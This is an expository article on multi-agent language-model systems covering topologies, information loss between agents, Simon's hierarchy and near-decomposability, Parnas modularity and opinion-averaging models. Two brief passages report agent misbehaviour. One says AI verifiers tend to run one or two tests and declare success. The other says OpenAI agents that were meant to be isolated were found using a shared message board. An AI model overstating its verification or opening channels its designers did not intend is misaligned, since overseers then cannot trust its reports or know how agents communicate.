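# Hierarchy, modularity and emergent behaviour in multi-agent AI systems

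## AI agents working in groups

A multi-agent system is a group of two or more AI agents that affect one another by sending messages or by working in the same environment, such as a shared set of files. An agent is a program that repeatedly observes its situation, decides what to do next and acts towards a goal. Most agents now run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies use groups of agents to search the web, write software and analyse businesses. A group can be as small as one agent that writes code and another that tests it, or it can include thousands of agents. In 2026, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

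### How one agent works

A language model by itself only takes in text and returns text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, which is ordinary code wrapped around the model. The harness assembles the prompt, reads the model's output, carries out any action the output requests, such as a web search, and feeds the result back for the next round. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system* defines agents more briefly as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

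*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) formalises the agent loop. At step t, the agent has a history h_t, which begins with the task. The model chooses an action based on that history, α_t = π(h_t), and the environment returns an observation, o_t = E(α_t). The harness appends both to the history, h_{t+1} = h_t ⊕ (α_t, o_t), and the loop repeats. For example, if the history contains a search for "pandas" and the reply "Found 5 files", the next action might be to open one of those files.

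Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). When the history grows longer than this, the harness has to cut part of it. In Anthropic's research system the limit was 200,000 tokens, so the lead agent saved its plan to a separate memory at the start so that the plan would not be lost if the harness cut the history.

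### Why people use more than one

An agent's performance can decline well before its context window is full. In a long programming session, every file the agent has read and every tangent it has followed stays in the context, as Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) explains. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) gives the example of a customer-support agent that looks up an order while diagnosing a technical fault. The lookup adds more than 2,000 tokens of order history, nearly all of it useless for the diagnosis, and the model's answers get worse. If a second agent does the lookup in its own window, it can return only the 50 to 100 tokens the first agent needs. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) describes a cheaper variant in which small models read the raw text and a larger one coordinates them.

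Another reason to use several agents is that they can work in parallel. When Anthropic asked its research system for all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500, a single agent searching step by step failed to find the answer, while a lead agent that split the job among subagents succeeded. Working in parallel improves coverage more than speed, because the group does so much more computation in total that it often finishes later than one agent would.

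Agents in a group can also specialise. An agent with more than about 20 tools struggles to pick the right one, so a business that connects three software platforms, each with 10 to 15 operations, may do better with one agent per platform. Checking can be a separate job too, because a verifier needs only the finished work and the criteria for success. It can test a program without knowing why its author wrote it that way. However, verifiers tend to run one or two tests, see them pass and declare success.

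None of this makes a group of agents the default choice. Anthropic reports that some teams spent months building elaborate multi-agent systems, then got equivalent results by improving a single agent's prompt. This carries some weight because Anthropic sells tokens, and groups use several times as many as a single agent.

### Four ways to connect them

A group's topology is the pattern of links along which its agents can pass information. Kim and colleagues distinguish it from the orchestration policy, which covers how the group combines results, whether one agent can overrule another, and when the work stops. They compare four basic arrangements, and a single task can show how these differ.

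Kim and colleagues describe a run in which a single agent researched a company merger. It searched the web for merger news and got surface results, searched the companies' official filings without going deep, and spent its remaining turns on one source after another without covering enough material. Suppose that two facts decide whether the merger will happen. The merger agreement, which is deep in the filings, lapses if the deal has not closed by the end of June. A trade newspaper reports that a regulator has just opened a review that will probably last until autumn. Three agents share the work, with one reading news, one reading filings, and one studying the effect on operations.

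**Independent agents.** Each agent works alone, and a final step merges the outputs.

news → combiner; filings → combiner; operations → combiner

In Kim and colleagues' version, the combiner joins the texts together without comparing them. The finished report therefore has the June deadline on one page and the autumn review on another, and no agent has connected the two. Other designs give every agent the whole question and take a vote, which helps if each agent could have found the answer alone, but in this case none of them could.

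**An orchestrator with workers.** An orchestrator is an agent that assigns work to other agents and combines their results.

orchestrator ↔ news; orchestrator ↔ filings; orchestrator ↔ operations

In Kim and colleagues' example of this arrangement, one worker covers regulation and news, a second covers filings and a third covers operational impact. The orchestrator reads all three reports, so it can detect that the deadline conflicts with the review and send the filings agent back to look for an extension clause. This works only if the two workers that found those facts included them in their reports. The instructions the orchestrator gives its workers also matter. When Anthropic's lead agent told subagents only to research "the semiconductor shortage", one investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

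**Peers.** Every agent can talk to every other, and nobody is in charge.

news ↔ filings; filings ↔ operations; news ↔ operations

The agents exchange findings over several rounds until they agree. The filings agent receives news of the review directly from the news agent while the text of the agreement is still in its context window, so it can check the deadline at once. But the number of links grows quickly with the number of agents. Linking every pair of n peers takes n(n − 1)/2 links, which is three for three agents and 45 for ten, whereas an orchestrator with ten workers needs only ten.

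**A mixture.** An orchestrator assigns and assembles the work, and some of the workers can also talk to one another.

orchestrator ↔ each worker; news ↔ filings

The filings agent can ask the news agent one question without going through the orchestrator, which still writes the final report. Kim and colleagues measured higher overhead for this arrangement than for the other three.

These diagrams show what a designer intends, and the links in a running system may differ. For example, in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposedly isolated from one another turned out to be using a shared message board.

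### What a message leaves out

In all four arrangements, the filings agent reads hundreds of pages and passes on perhaps a paragraph. Kim and colleagues use the term "coordination tax" for the overhead of compressing one agent's information into messages for another. Anthropic compares this to a game of telephone, in which each handoff loses information. For instance, an agent that writes tests for another agent's code lacks the first agent's reasons for building it that way.

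The loss can be total even when every message is accurate. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) imagine one agent that knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another that knows which one arrived. Each type is equally likely. Asked how probable it is that the two match, each agent correctly answers 50%, whatever it has seen. Sharing these answers doesn't help them settle the question, although their combined observations would. In the merger example, the filings agent might report an 80% chance of completion and the news agent 70%, and neither would consider the deadline and the review together.

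Chu and Shen define the loss as the uncertainty about the outcome given the reports, minus the uncertainty given all the underlying evidence. This is H(Y | P) − H(Y | U), where Y is the outcome, P is the reported probabilities and U is the evidence. The formula leaves out any information that all the agents share from the start. For the connectors, the loss is one bit, which is the whole answer. For sensors whose readings are independent given the true state of the machine, the loss is zero, so the reported probabilities are sufficient. Whether a summary is good enough therefore depends on how the pieces of evidence relate to one another, which the agent writing the summary may not be able to know.

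In Chu and Shen's experiments with product orders, agents reached the right answer in 44 of 60 cases when they exchanged probabilities, and in all 60 when they passed on the specifications themselves. Choosing what to send also caused errors. One agent held a table of 16 or 64 entries, and another knew which entry mattered. When the table holder had to send first, within a limit of 64 tokens, the group answered 74 of 100 cases correctly. When the other agent could ask first, the group answered all 100 correctly. Asking first no longer helped once a more compact code let the whole table fit into the message. Even when the receiving model got a full table of 1,024 entries, it answered 3 of 25 cases incorrectly until the researchers gave it more room to reason.

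Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, turn the point into a general argument against dividing work. Let C be the full context that one agent could have, and M the messages that a group would produce from it. Because M derives from C alone, it cannot contain more information about the right answer Y than C does. This is the data processing inequality, I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M). An agent that holds C could write the messages itself and then reason from them, so it can do at least as well as an agent that sees only the messages.

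This holds for a reader that makes perfect use of C, and Tran and Kiela accept that real models do not. The inequality does not guarantee that a context the model reads badly is at least as good as the messages, so a well-designed group may do better than a single agent that loses track of a long text. *PACE* (2026) adds that tasks may need separate contexts or tools running in parallel, in which case the comparison with a single agent that sees everything no longer applies. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) treats the single agent as the uncompressed end of a range, and argues that weaker models benefit from more compression because irrelevant text distracts them more. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* that a short message beats the raw text when the savings outweigh what the message omits and what the receiver fails to use. Passing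 context between agents therefore does lose information, but the result can still be better overall, as it was when the support agent worked without the order history.

Some researchers propose that agents pass each other their internal states instead of words. *Beyond tokens* (2026) calculates that each token carries at most about 15 to 17 bits, while the internal state behind it has a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits. This ratio exaggerates the loss, because not all of that capacity holds useful content, but reducing the state to a single word does discard information about the alternatives and the model's uncertainty.

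### Before language models

Researchers were dividing problems among programs long before language-model agents existed. In the 1970s, Erman and Lesser's *A Multi-Level Organization for Problem Solving* described a design in which separate expert modules post hypotheses on a shared data structure, the blackboard, where other modules can examine and revise them. Their example was Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system. In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues also presented it as a general framework for getting independent processes to cooperate. The modules don't need to address one another because each reads and writes to the blackboard. Several language-model agents editing one folder of files can work in much the same way.

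*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes programs that negotiate over who does each task. In a simulated network for tracking vehicles, some nodes had computing power but no sensors, and others had sensors but little computing power. A node with a task acted as its manager and broadcast an announcement. Sensor nodes ranked the announcements by distance and sent a bid to the nearest manager, which awarded contracts to a set of bidders that covered its area. A contractor could split its task and become a manager itself, so a hierarchy formed as tasks were divided, and no node was permanently in command. Smith also wanted to limit communication, so announcements carried only an abbreviated description of the task.

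*Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (Davis and Smith, 1981) set out the wider field, using as its model a group of human experts who each work mostly alone and occasionally pause to ask for help or hand over results. Davis and Smith thought that coordinating twenty medium-sized machines might prove easier than building one machine twenty times as large. They also described a dilemma that persists. Any node with a unique role, especially one that directs all the others, is a potential bottleneck. But if no node directs the others, none has a view of the whole system, and organising each subset of tasks well does not necessarily make the whole system well organised.

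Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, warn that builders of language-model agents risk reinventing this work. The warning is fair, though the new systems differ in how they communicate. Smith's nodes exchanged messages in a small formal language whose terms the designer had defined in advance. Because language-model agents can take tasks in plain English, they can accept ones that nobody foresaw, but they can also misread them, as the subagents did with the semiconductor shortage.

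Anthropic's engineers found that small changes to their lead agent altered the subagents' behaviour in ways they could not predict, and they concluded that understanding each agent was not enough. The same is true of the merger example. The three agents had the same abilities in every version and found the same two facts, but whether any of them noticed that the deal would miss its deadline depended on which agents could pass information to which others.

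## Hierarchy and modularity

"Hierarchy" can mean parts within parts or a chain of command, and a group of agents can have one without the other. A group is modular only if people can change one part without disturbing the rest, which a division of labour does not guarantee. For example, an orchestrator directing three workers with separate jobs forms a chain of command, but the system may not contain nested parts or be modular. Writers on agents often take these ideas from Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). As Levin notes in *The Architect of Complexity*, that paper interweaves complexity, hierarchy, modularity and near-decomposability (strong interaction within subsystems, weak interaction between them), so it is easy to confuse them.

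### Parts within parts and chains of command

Simon defined a hierarchy as a system of interrelated subsystems, each of which is also a hierarchy, down to some lowest level of elementary parts. This is a nested hierarchy, like a body, which contains organs, which contain tissues, which contain cells. The higher levels need not control the lower ones. A book, for example, is a nested hierarchy of chapters, sections and paragraphs. The choice of lowest level depends on the purpose. Astronomers can treat a whole star as elementary, and people who study groups of agents can usually treat a single agent that way, although it contains a model and a harness.

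In an authority hierarchy, some agents direct others. Simon calls this a "formal hierarchy", in which each unit has a boss and a set of subordinate units, and the boss of each subordinate unit reports directly to the boss of the whole unit. Arbib's *A Note on a Heterarchy of Values* describes an older and stricter sense, in which an official has complete control over everyone below them in their jurisdiction. Few orchestrators have that much control, because a worker can misread its instructions.

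Simon also introduced the term span for the number of subsystems directly under one unit, by analogy with a manager's span of control. An orchestrator with ten workers has a span of ten. If it instead directs two deputies with five workers each, its span is two and each deputy's is five.

Nesting and command can divide the same agents differently. Suppose a bank studies two mergers at once, each with its own orchestrator directing a news agent and a filings agent. The two news agents share a memory of press reports and consult it constantly, while each hears from its orchestrator only twice. The news agents are in separate groups under the chain of command, but they would be in the same group if agents were grouped by how much they interact. Simon identified social hierarchies in this second way, by looking for clusters in a chart of who talks to whom. He remarked that even in human organisations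 "the formal hierarchy exists only on paper", because real organisations have many links besides the lines of authority.

### Four hard cases

By Simon's definition, a volume of gas is a nested hierarchy because it contains molecules, which contain atoms, which contain smaller particles, even though nothing in it is in command. Simon called it a "flat" hierarchy because the number of molecules directly under the whole has no limit, and he noted that people ordinarily use "hierarchy" only for systems with a small or moderate number of subsystems. A system in which a thousand identical agents answer the same question separately and a simple program counts their votes is close to a flat hierarchy of this kind.

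A **market** also has a very wide top level with nobody in charge, but most of the firms in it have bosses, so whether it is an authority hierarchy depends on which level you look at. In Smith's contract net, where programs bid for tasks, authority also varies from one contract to the next.

The term **heterarchy** comes from McCulloch (1945), *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets*, a study of how nerve cells settle a choice between incompatible acts. In a hierarchy of values, one aim beats all the others, another loses to all the others, and if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. McCulloch drew a circuit of six neurons in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the three cannot be ranked. Authority can also be circular. Suppose a planner assigns the coder's work, the coder decides which tests the tester runs, and the tester can veto the planner's plans.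 One agent in each pair has authority over the other, but no agent has authority over both of the others.

Crumley's encyclopedia entry *Heterarchy* uses the word more broadly, for elements that are unranked or could be ranked in several ways. She adds that computer scientists have applied it to subroutines that can call one another, and that a hierarchy is mathematically a special case of heterarchy. This definition is so broad that calling a group of agents a heterarchy conveys little unless one also says which relations have no fixed order.

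*From Manufacturing Event Logs to Simulation* (2026) describes a system that turns a factory's records into a simulation of the factory. An orchestrator takes its sub-agents through four phases. The sub-agents fetch their context from a shared store of reports, which keeps the orchestrator's messages short. In one phase, three agents extract information in parallel, and a fourth, which fits statistical distributions, then uses their outputs. The fourth agent's results depend on the other three, although none of the four commands another. A chart of the authority hierarchy would leave out these dependencies, so an accurate map of the group must also show what each agent reads and writes.

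Agents can be usefully linked through shared state, meaning storage that several agents can read or change. *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) describes a system that generates simulated conversations for training. Its orchestrator may send a query to a finance agent and then another to a disputes agent, and both read and update a single record. Without shared state, the two agents can give incompatible facts five to ten turns into the conversation.

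### Modules and interfaces

A module is a part of a system that people can change or replace with little effect on the rest, because it interacts with the rest only through a defined interface. The interface is everything the other parts may rely on, such as the requests they can make and the form of the answers. How the module produces those answers stays hidden. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) divided one small program in two ways and showed that having separate parts is not enough to limit the effects of a change.

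The program takes lines of text and lists every circular shift of every line in alphabetical order. From "red brick house" it also makes "brick house red" and "house red brick". In the first design, each step is a module. One module reads the text, one makes the shifts, one sorts them and one prints them, while a master control runs the others in sequence. These modules share the stored text and tables directly, so their programmers have to know the storage format, which packs four characters into each unit of memory. If the packing changes, every module has to change.

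In the second design, a line-storage module holds the text, and the other modules call its functions to retrieve parts of it, such as the third character of the second word in line five. Only the line-storage module depends on how the characters are packed, so changing the packing affects no other module. Both designs have a master control and the same chain of command, but they differ in how much each module depends on the internal details of the others.

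Parnas concluded that designers should list the decisions that are difficult or likely to change and give each module one of these to hide, rather than start from a flowchart of the steps. Many groups of agents are divided by step, with one agent to research, one to write and one to review, and the factory system's four phases are also steps in a pipeline. The factory system may still be fairly modular, since its agents use purpose-built functions to analyse the factory's records and to read and write reports. If those functions hide the storage format, a programmer can change the format without changing the agents. Parnas's line storage was also shared state, so sharing files does not by itself make a group less modular. It becomes a problem when agents rely on details of the files that somebody may want to change.

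An interface can also specify too much. Parnas admitted that his second design specified the order in which the shifts appear, which needlessly ruled out a version that produced them already in alphabetical order. This problem is harder to avoid when agents write to each other in English, because the receiving model may respond to wording or layout that nobody meant as part of the interface. Modularity can also slow a system down. Parnas warned that his second design would run much less efficiently if every function call went through an elaborate procedure, and between agents each call may be a message that one model has to write and another has to read.

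### A modularity score for networks

To apply Parnas's idea, one has to know what each part relies on. Network researchers use a score that needs only a list of links. Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, define it for a network that someone has divided into groups:

Q = Σ (e_ii − a_i²)

Here e_ii is the share of all links that lie inside group i, and a_i is the share of all link ends attached to members of group i. If links joined those ends at random, about a_i² of all links would fall inside group i. Q is therefore the share of links inside groups minus the share expected by chance. The subtraction is necessary because putting everyone in one group places every link inside a group. In that case Q = 1 − 1² = 0.

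In a system of six agents split into two teams of three, each agent is linked to both of its teammates, and one more link joins the teams. Each team has 3/7 of the links inside it and half of all the link ends, so the modularity of this division is Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. Newman and Girvan report that networks with strong groupings typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. When the groups are not known in advance, researchers can search for the division with the highest Q. In *Modularity and community structure in networks*, Newman calls this one of the most sensitive methods, though some ways of searching take a lot of computing.

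A system can be modular in Parnas's sense but not by this score. If an orchestrator's workers never talk to one another, no division of the group scores above 0, even if each worker is perfectly replaceable. The score also depends on what counts as a link. Suppose the orchestrator has six workers in two trios, and the members of each trio share files. If each pair of file-sharers also counts as linked, the best score rises from 0 to 0.22, which is reached by grouping the orchestrator with either trio.

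A chain of command with several levels can have very high modularity (Q) without having any close-knit teams. If an orchestrator directs four deputies, each deputy directs three team leaders, and each team leader directs three workers, the system has 53 agents and 52 links. Bagrow (2012), in *Communities and bottlenecks*, calculates a Q of about 0.7 for a tree of this shape, with each deputy's branch as a group, although no two workers are linked. In wider trees, Q can get arbitrarily close to 1. Q is high because a single link connects each branch to the rest of the tree, and a nearly isolated group raises Q even if it has only the minimum number of links needed to connect its members. Bagrow compares Q with partition density, which counts only the links beyond that minimum. Every tree has a partition density of zero when its groups are connected.

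The highest possible Q usually rises with network size, so *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) warns against comparing the scores of networks of very different sizes. If a group of 1,000 agents scores higher than a group of ten, that is weak evidence that the larger group is more modular. Random networks can also score high by chance, so it is useful to compare a network's score with those of random networks of the same size.

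### One without the other

Parnas called hierarchical structure and clean decomposition "two desirable but independent properties of a system structure". He used "hierarchy" to mean an ordering of the parts by which ones use which, with no circular dependencies. This ordering lets one remove the upper levels and still have something that works. Two examples show that hierarchies of nesting and of command are also independent of clean decomposition.

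A system can be hierarchical without being modular. Suppose the 53 agents in the tree all edit one spreadsheet, and each assumes that a certain column holds prices in dollars. The group has a complete chain of command and teams within teams, but if one worker starts entering euros, any of the other agents may produce wrong results, including agents in a different branch that never exchange messages with it.

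Suppose three companies run a translation agent, a fact-checking agent and a travel-booking agent, and each company publishes the requests its agent accepts. The fact-checker sends the translator foreign sources to read, and the translator sends the fact-checker unfamiliar names to check. Nobody is in command, no teams sit between the individual agents and the whole system, and Parnas's ordering is ruled out because the translator and the fact-checker depend on each other. Yet each company can change the model behind its agent without telling the others, as long as it keeps to the published interface. The system is therefore modular but not hierarchical, except in the sense that a gas counts as a flat hierarchy.

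### The watchmakers

Simon gave a reason to expect nested hierarchies among complex systems, in the form of a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora. The premises are these:

1. A watch has 1,000 parts, and the maker adds them one at a time.
2. Each time the maker adds a part, there is a 1% chance that the phone rings and interrupts the work (p = 0.01).
3. An unfinished assembly falls to pieces when the maker puts it down, but a finished one holds together.
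4. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly of 1,000 parts.
5. Hora builds 100 subassemblies of ten parts, joins these in tens to make ten larger ones, and joins those to make the watch. That is 111 assemblies with ten pieces in each.

Simon estimated that Hora finishes watches about 4,000 times faster than Tempus. Tempus completes about 44 attempts in a million, since 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.000044, whereas Hora completes nine in ten. Tempus therefore needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per finished assembly. Simon also estimated that Tempus loses about 100 parts' worth of work at each interruption and Hora about five, a factor of 20. Hora has to complete 111 times as many assemblies per watch, so the overall advantage is 20,000 × 20 / 111, or roughly 4,000.

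An exact calculation gives about half that. If each addition succeeds with probability 1 − p, and any interruption sends the maker back to the start, the expected number of additions needed to finish an assembly of n parts is

((1 − p)^(−n) − 1) / p

For Tempus, with n = 1,000, this is about 2.3 million. For Hora, with n = 10, it is about 10.6 per assembly, or 1,170 for all 111, so the ratio is about 2,000. Simon's figure is too high because he counted about five parts for each of Hora's attempts. That is about right for an interrupted attempt, but most of Hora's attempts succeed, and a finished subassembly takes ten parts.

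The advantage also depends heavily on how often the watchmakers are interrupted. At one interruption per 1,000 additions, Tempus needs about 1,720 additions and Hora about 1,120, making Hora only about 1.5 times as fast. With no interruptions, Tempus is faster, needing 1,000 additions to Hora's 1,110, because joining subassemblies is extra work. At the original 1% rate, a watchmaker who made the subassemblies as small as possible, by joining everything in pairs, would need about 2,030 additions, well above Hora's 1,170. Simon did not take his own number seriously as an estimate for biological evolution, but he concluded from the story that the time needed to form a complex system depends critically on how many stable intermediate forms are available.

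The third premise matters most, because Hora would lose his whole advantage if finished subassemblies also fell apart. The story also assumes that the finished pieces fit together and that a watch can be built in pieces at all, but some tasks go worse when a group divides them.

Even if we grant every premise, the argument supports nesting but not command, because no subassembly in Hora's watch directs another. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) applies Simon's paper to language-model agents. It argues that their limited context windows resemble the limited attention of human workers, so the group should be made reliable through the structure of the organisation rather than the training of each agent. The resemblance is a good reason to divide long work into pieces, but it doesn't show that training matters less, and the watchmaker example is no reason to put one agent in charge of the pieces.

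The argument also concerns how quickly a system comes together, not how well it behaves afterwards. In Simon's account, the forms that survive are the stable ones, and a stable form can be harmful. A group of agents that writes software in separately tested pieces gains the same speed whether the software is malicious or does accounting.

### What counts as a finished piece of work

Simon extended the story to problem-solving, where a partial result that is "recognizable progress toward the goal" takes the place of a stable subassembly. His example was a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. Trying whole combinations blindly takes about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500. This works because the click reliably marks a correct setting and turning one dial never disturbs another.

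A machine-checked proof comes close to meeting both. *ProsaBuddy* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proves lemmas about whether computer tasks will meet their deadlines. A primary agent splits a lemma into subgoals and gives each to a subagent, and the proof checker Rocq tests the results. In the paper's illustration, the proof of subgoal A succeeds but that of B fails, so the primary agent keeps A, splits B into C and D, and tries again. The checker also tests the split itself, by provisionally accepting every subgoal and confirming that the original lemma would follow. The system therefore does not have to assume, as Simon does in his story, that the pieces will fit together.

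A passed test is less secure, because it covers only the cases that somebody thought to test and its result can become out of date. If a second worker edits a shared file that the tested code relies on, the code may stop working while the record still shows a pass. Modules help because a change behind an interface is less likely to break finished work elsewhere. Keeping unfinished work separate also helps. *MarkovSim* (2026) describes a system for building computer simulations in which an agent makes its attempts on a temporary copy of the model. In one run, a step took four attempts, and the real model did not change until the agent committed the step. This protects earlier work from failed attempts, although a committed step can still be wrong.

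In the watchmakers' story, an interruption is obvious and the maker starts the assembly again, but an agent can make a mistake of that kind and carry on. If each of 1,000 steps has a 1% chance of an unnoticed error, and the errors are independent, the chance that all the steps are right is again about 44 in a million, and grouping them in tens makes no difference. Dividing a task helps only if something checks the pieces. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) divides a task until each call to the model covers a single step, and acknowledges that this makes every step a possible point of failure. In return, the system can correct errors at each step and discard an answer with a suspicious structure before the next step builds on it.

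## Near-decomposability

A system is nearly decomposable when interaction is strong within its subsystems and weak but nonzero between them. Near-decomposability concerns how a system behaves while it runs, whereas modularity in Parnas's sense concerns what people can change in a design. It affects how long a disturbance in one team takes to reach another, and how much an observer has to know about one team to predict the other. Simon and Ando (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, set out the main result for economic models, and Simon extended it to organisations and molecules a year later.

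### Rooms and cubicles

Simon explained the idea with a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Inside, well-insulated walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first, the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. A few hours later, the cubicles in each room are at nearly the same temperature, but some rooms may still be much warmer than others. After several days, the temperature is nearly uniform throughout the building.

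We can write this as a matrix whose entry r_ij is the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference. The rate is zero if the two share no wall, large if they are neighbours in the same room, and small if a room wall separates them. If the cubicles are listed room by room, the large entries all fall in square blocks along the diagonal, one block per room. Every entry outside the blocks is at most a small number ε, and if ε were zero, the rooms would be separate systems.

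A system with a matrix like this has two properties:

1. In the short run, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others.
2. In the long run, each subsystem depends on the others only through aggregates, such as a room's average temperature.

Once temperatures have evened out across the cubicles in each room, one thermometer per room is enough to track the temperature of the whole building. Simon and Ando described such a system as a combination of simpler ones: an independent subsystem for each block (here, a room) and an aggregate system with one variable per block.

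No fixed threshold for ε defines near-decomposability. Simon accepted that very few of all conceivable systems would qualify under a strict limit, though he thought that nature contained many. Whether a system qualifies also depends on the time-scale. Weinberger, in *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations*, points out that subsystems are never fully independent, only independent enough over a short enough period. Cause and effect can also look different at different time-scales. For example, adding a bucket of water to a bath with the tap running and the drain open makes the drain flow faster for a while, but the outflow eventually settles back to match the tap.

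### Four agents in two teams

Agents that share estimates can move toward agreement, much as cubicles that exchange heat move toward the same temperature. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) starts from the DeGroot model, a standard account of how opinions spread among people. In each round, every agent replaces its estimate with a weighted average of the group's estimates, b_i(t+1) = Σ_j W_ij b_j(t), where W_ij is the weight that agent i gives to agent j.

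Suppose four agents are estimating how many days a software project will take. A1 and A2 are one team, and B1 and B2 are the other. Each row shows the weights that one agent uses:

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A2 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| B2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.60 |

Here ε is 0.01. If the agents start with estimates of 20, 40, 60 and 100 days, they go on as follows:

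| Round | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| 1 | 28.8 | 33.2 | 74.6 | 83.4 |
| 3 | 32.8 | 33.0 | 76.9 | 77.3 |
| 17 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| 100 | 54.6 | 54.6 | 55.4 | 55.4 |

After three rounds, teammates agree to within half a day, while the teams are still 44 days apart. Each round multiplies the disagreement within a team by 0.60 − 0.38 = 0.22, because the outsiders influence both teammates equally and so don't change the difference between them. The gap between the team averages shrinks much more slowly. Each team gives its own average a weight of 0.98 and the other team's 0.02, so each round multiplies the gap by 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and the gap takes about 17 rounds to halve.

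From about the third round, one number per team describes the group almost as well as four separate estimates. Hartfiel (1996), in *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem*, describes the same two stages in terms of successive powers of the matrix. The rows within each block soon become nearly identical, and much later all the rows in the matrix do. After three rounds, each agent's estimate is a weighted average, with a weight of about 47% on each starting estimate from its own team and 3% on each one from the other team. Eventually, all four starting estimates have a weight of 25%.

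If each agent instead gives 0.43 to itself and 0.19 to each of the other three, both factors are 0.24. After three rounds all four estimates lie between 54.5 and 55.6. Teammates agree with each other no sooner than they agree with everyone else, so one number per team is never a useful summary.

### Why such a group is easier to understand

Simon argued that people can understand many complex systems only because those systems are nearly decomposable. If parts of different subsystems affect one another only in aggregate, an observer can ignore how each part of one subsystem affects each part of another. For example, one can study how two nations interact without examining how each citizen of one deals with each citizen of the other.

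Near-decomposability can greatly reduce the number of influences an observer has to study. A group of 100 agents has 9,900 possible influences of one agent on another. If the agents form ten nearly independent teams of ten, the observer can study the 90 influences within each team and then the 90 between whole teams, for a total of 990.

Simon also considered that the systems we understand may be mostly hierarchical because we fail to notice the others. He left this open, although he thought the watchmaker argument gave an independent reason to expect hierarchies. This is a practical worry for AI agents, because an observer who sorts agents into teams and tracks one number per team will get a simple description whether or not the teams are really separate.

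The mathematics also requires that agents combine influences roughly linearly, that links between teams stay weak, and that nothing interacts strongly with every team at once. A group of agents may not meet these conditions.

### Do agents average?

Weighted averaging is linear, meaning that doubling a cause doubles its effect, but language models don't necessarily average, and the evidence so far varies by model. In the simulated discussions of *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), agents built on DeepSeek V3 followed the DeGroot model closely, while those built on Mistral Large fitted it worst. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) cites conflicting results from other studies. Averaging models could describe the small groups studied by Abedini et al. and He et al., but the agents that Yazici et al. tested did not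 reach the consensus that the DeGroot model predicts.

Even agents that do average their estimates may never agree with their teammates. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a variant of DeGroot's, each agent keeps giving some weight to its own first estimate. An agent might plausibly do this if its original analysis is still in its context window. If the four agents above give their first estimates a weight of 0.2, B1 and B2, which start 40 days apart, stay almost ten days apart however long they talk. The model is still linear and the links between teams are still weak, but one number per team never fully replaces the separate estimates.

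Thresholds are a more serious problem. Suppose B1 has instructions to alert the client if its estimate passes 80 days, and the estimate stands at 79.8. If A1 raises its estimate by 30 days, B1's rises by only 0.3, but that is enough to trigger the alert. A link with a weight of 0.01 has had as large an effect as any link could. Language-model agents make many all-or-nothing choices like this, such as whether to run a command or declare a task finished.

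The philosopher Daniel Little raises the general objection to near-decomposability in the blog post *Simon on complexity*. In nonlinear systems, small initial differences can lead to large differences in outcome, which makes it hard to separate one subsystem's influence from another's. Little suggests that a broken phone chain or a leader's defection could decide whether a city rises in revolt. Simon added a favourable discussion of chaos theory to the 1996 edition of *The Sciences of the Artificial* but, as Little notes, did not change his position on near-decomposability.

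A nonlinear system can still behave approximately like the sum of its parts if the effects of each module's starting state fade quickly and the links between modules act slowly enough. Such a module returns to the same behaviour after a small disturbance, but an agent that has sent an alert or deleted a file does not.

Philosophers of science have had a similar dispute about the brain. Silberstein and Chemero, in *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, argue that some good explanations in neuroscience do not divide the system into parts with separate jobs. Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, argues that researchers can use the mathematics of dynamical systems and still decompose the system. With AI agents, it is usually clear what the parts are, but harder to tell how much of their inner detail an observer can ignore.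 A single agent's threshold may be too important to leave out.

### Weak links over a long run

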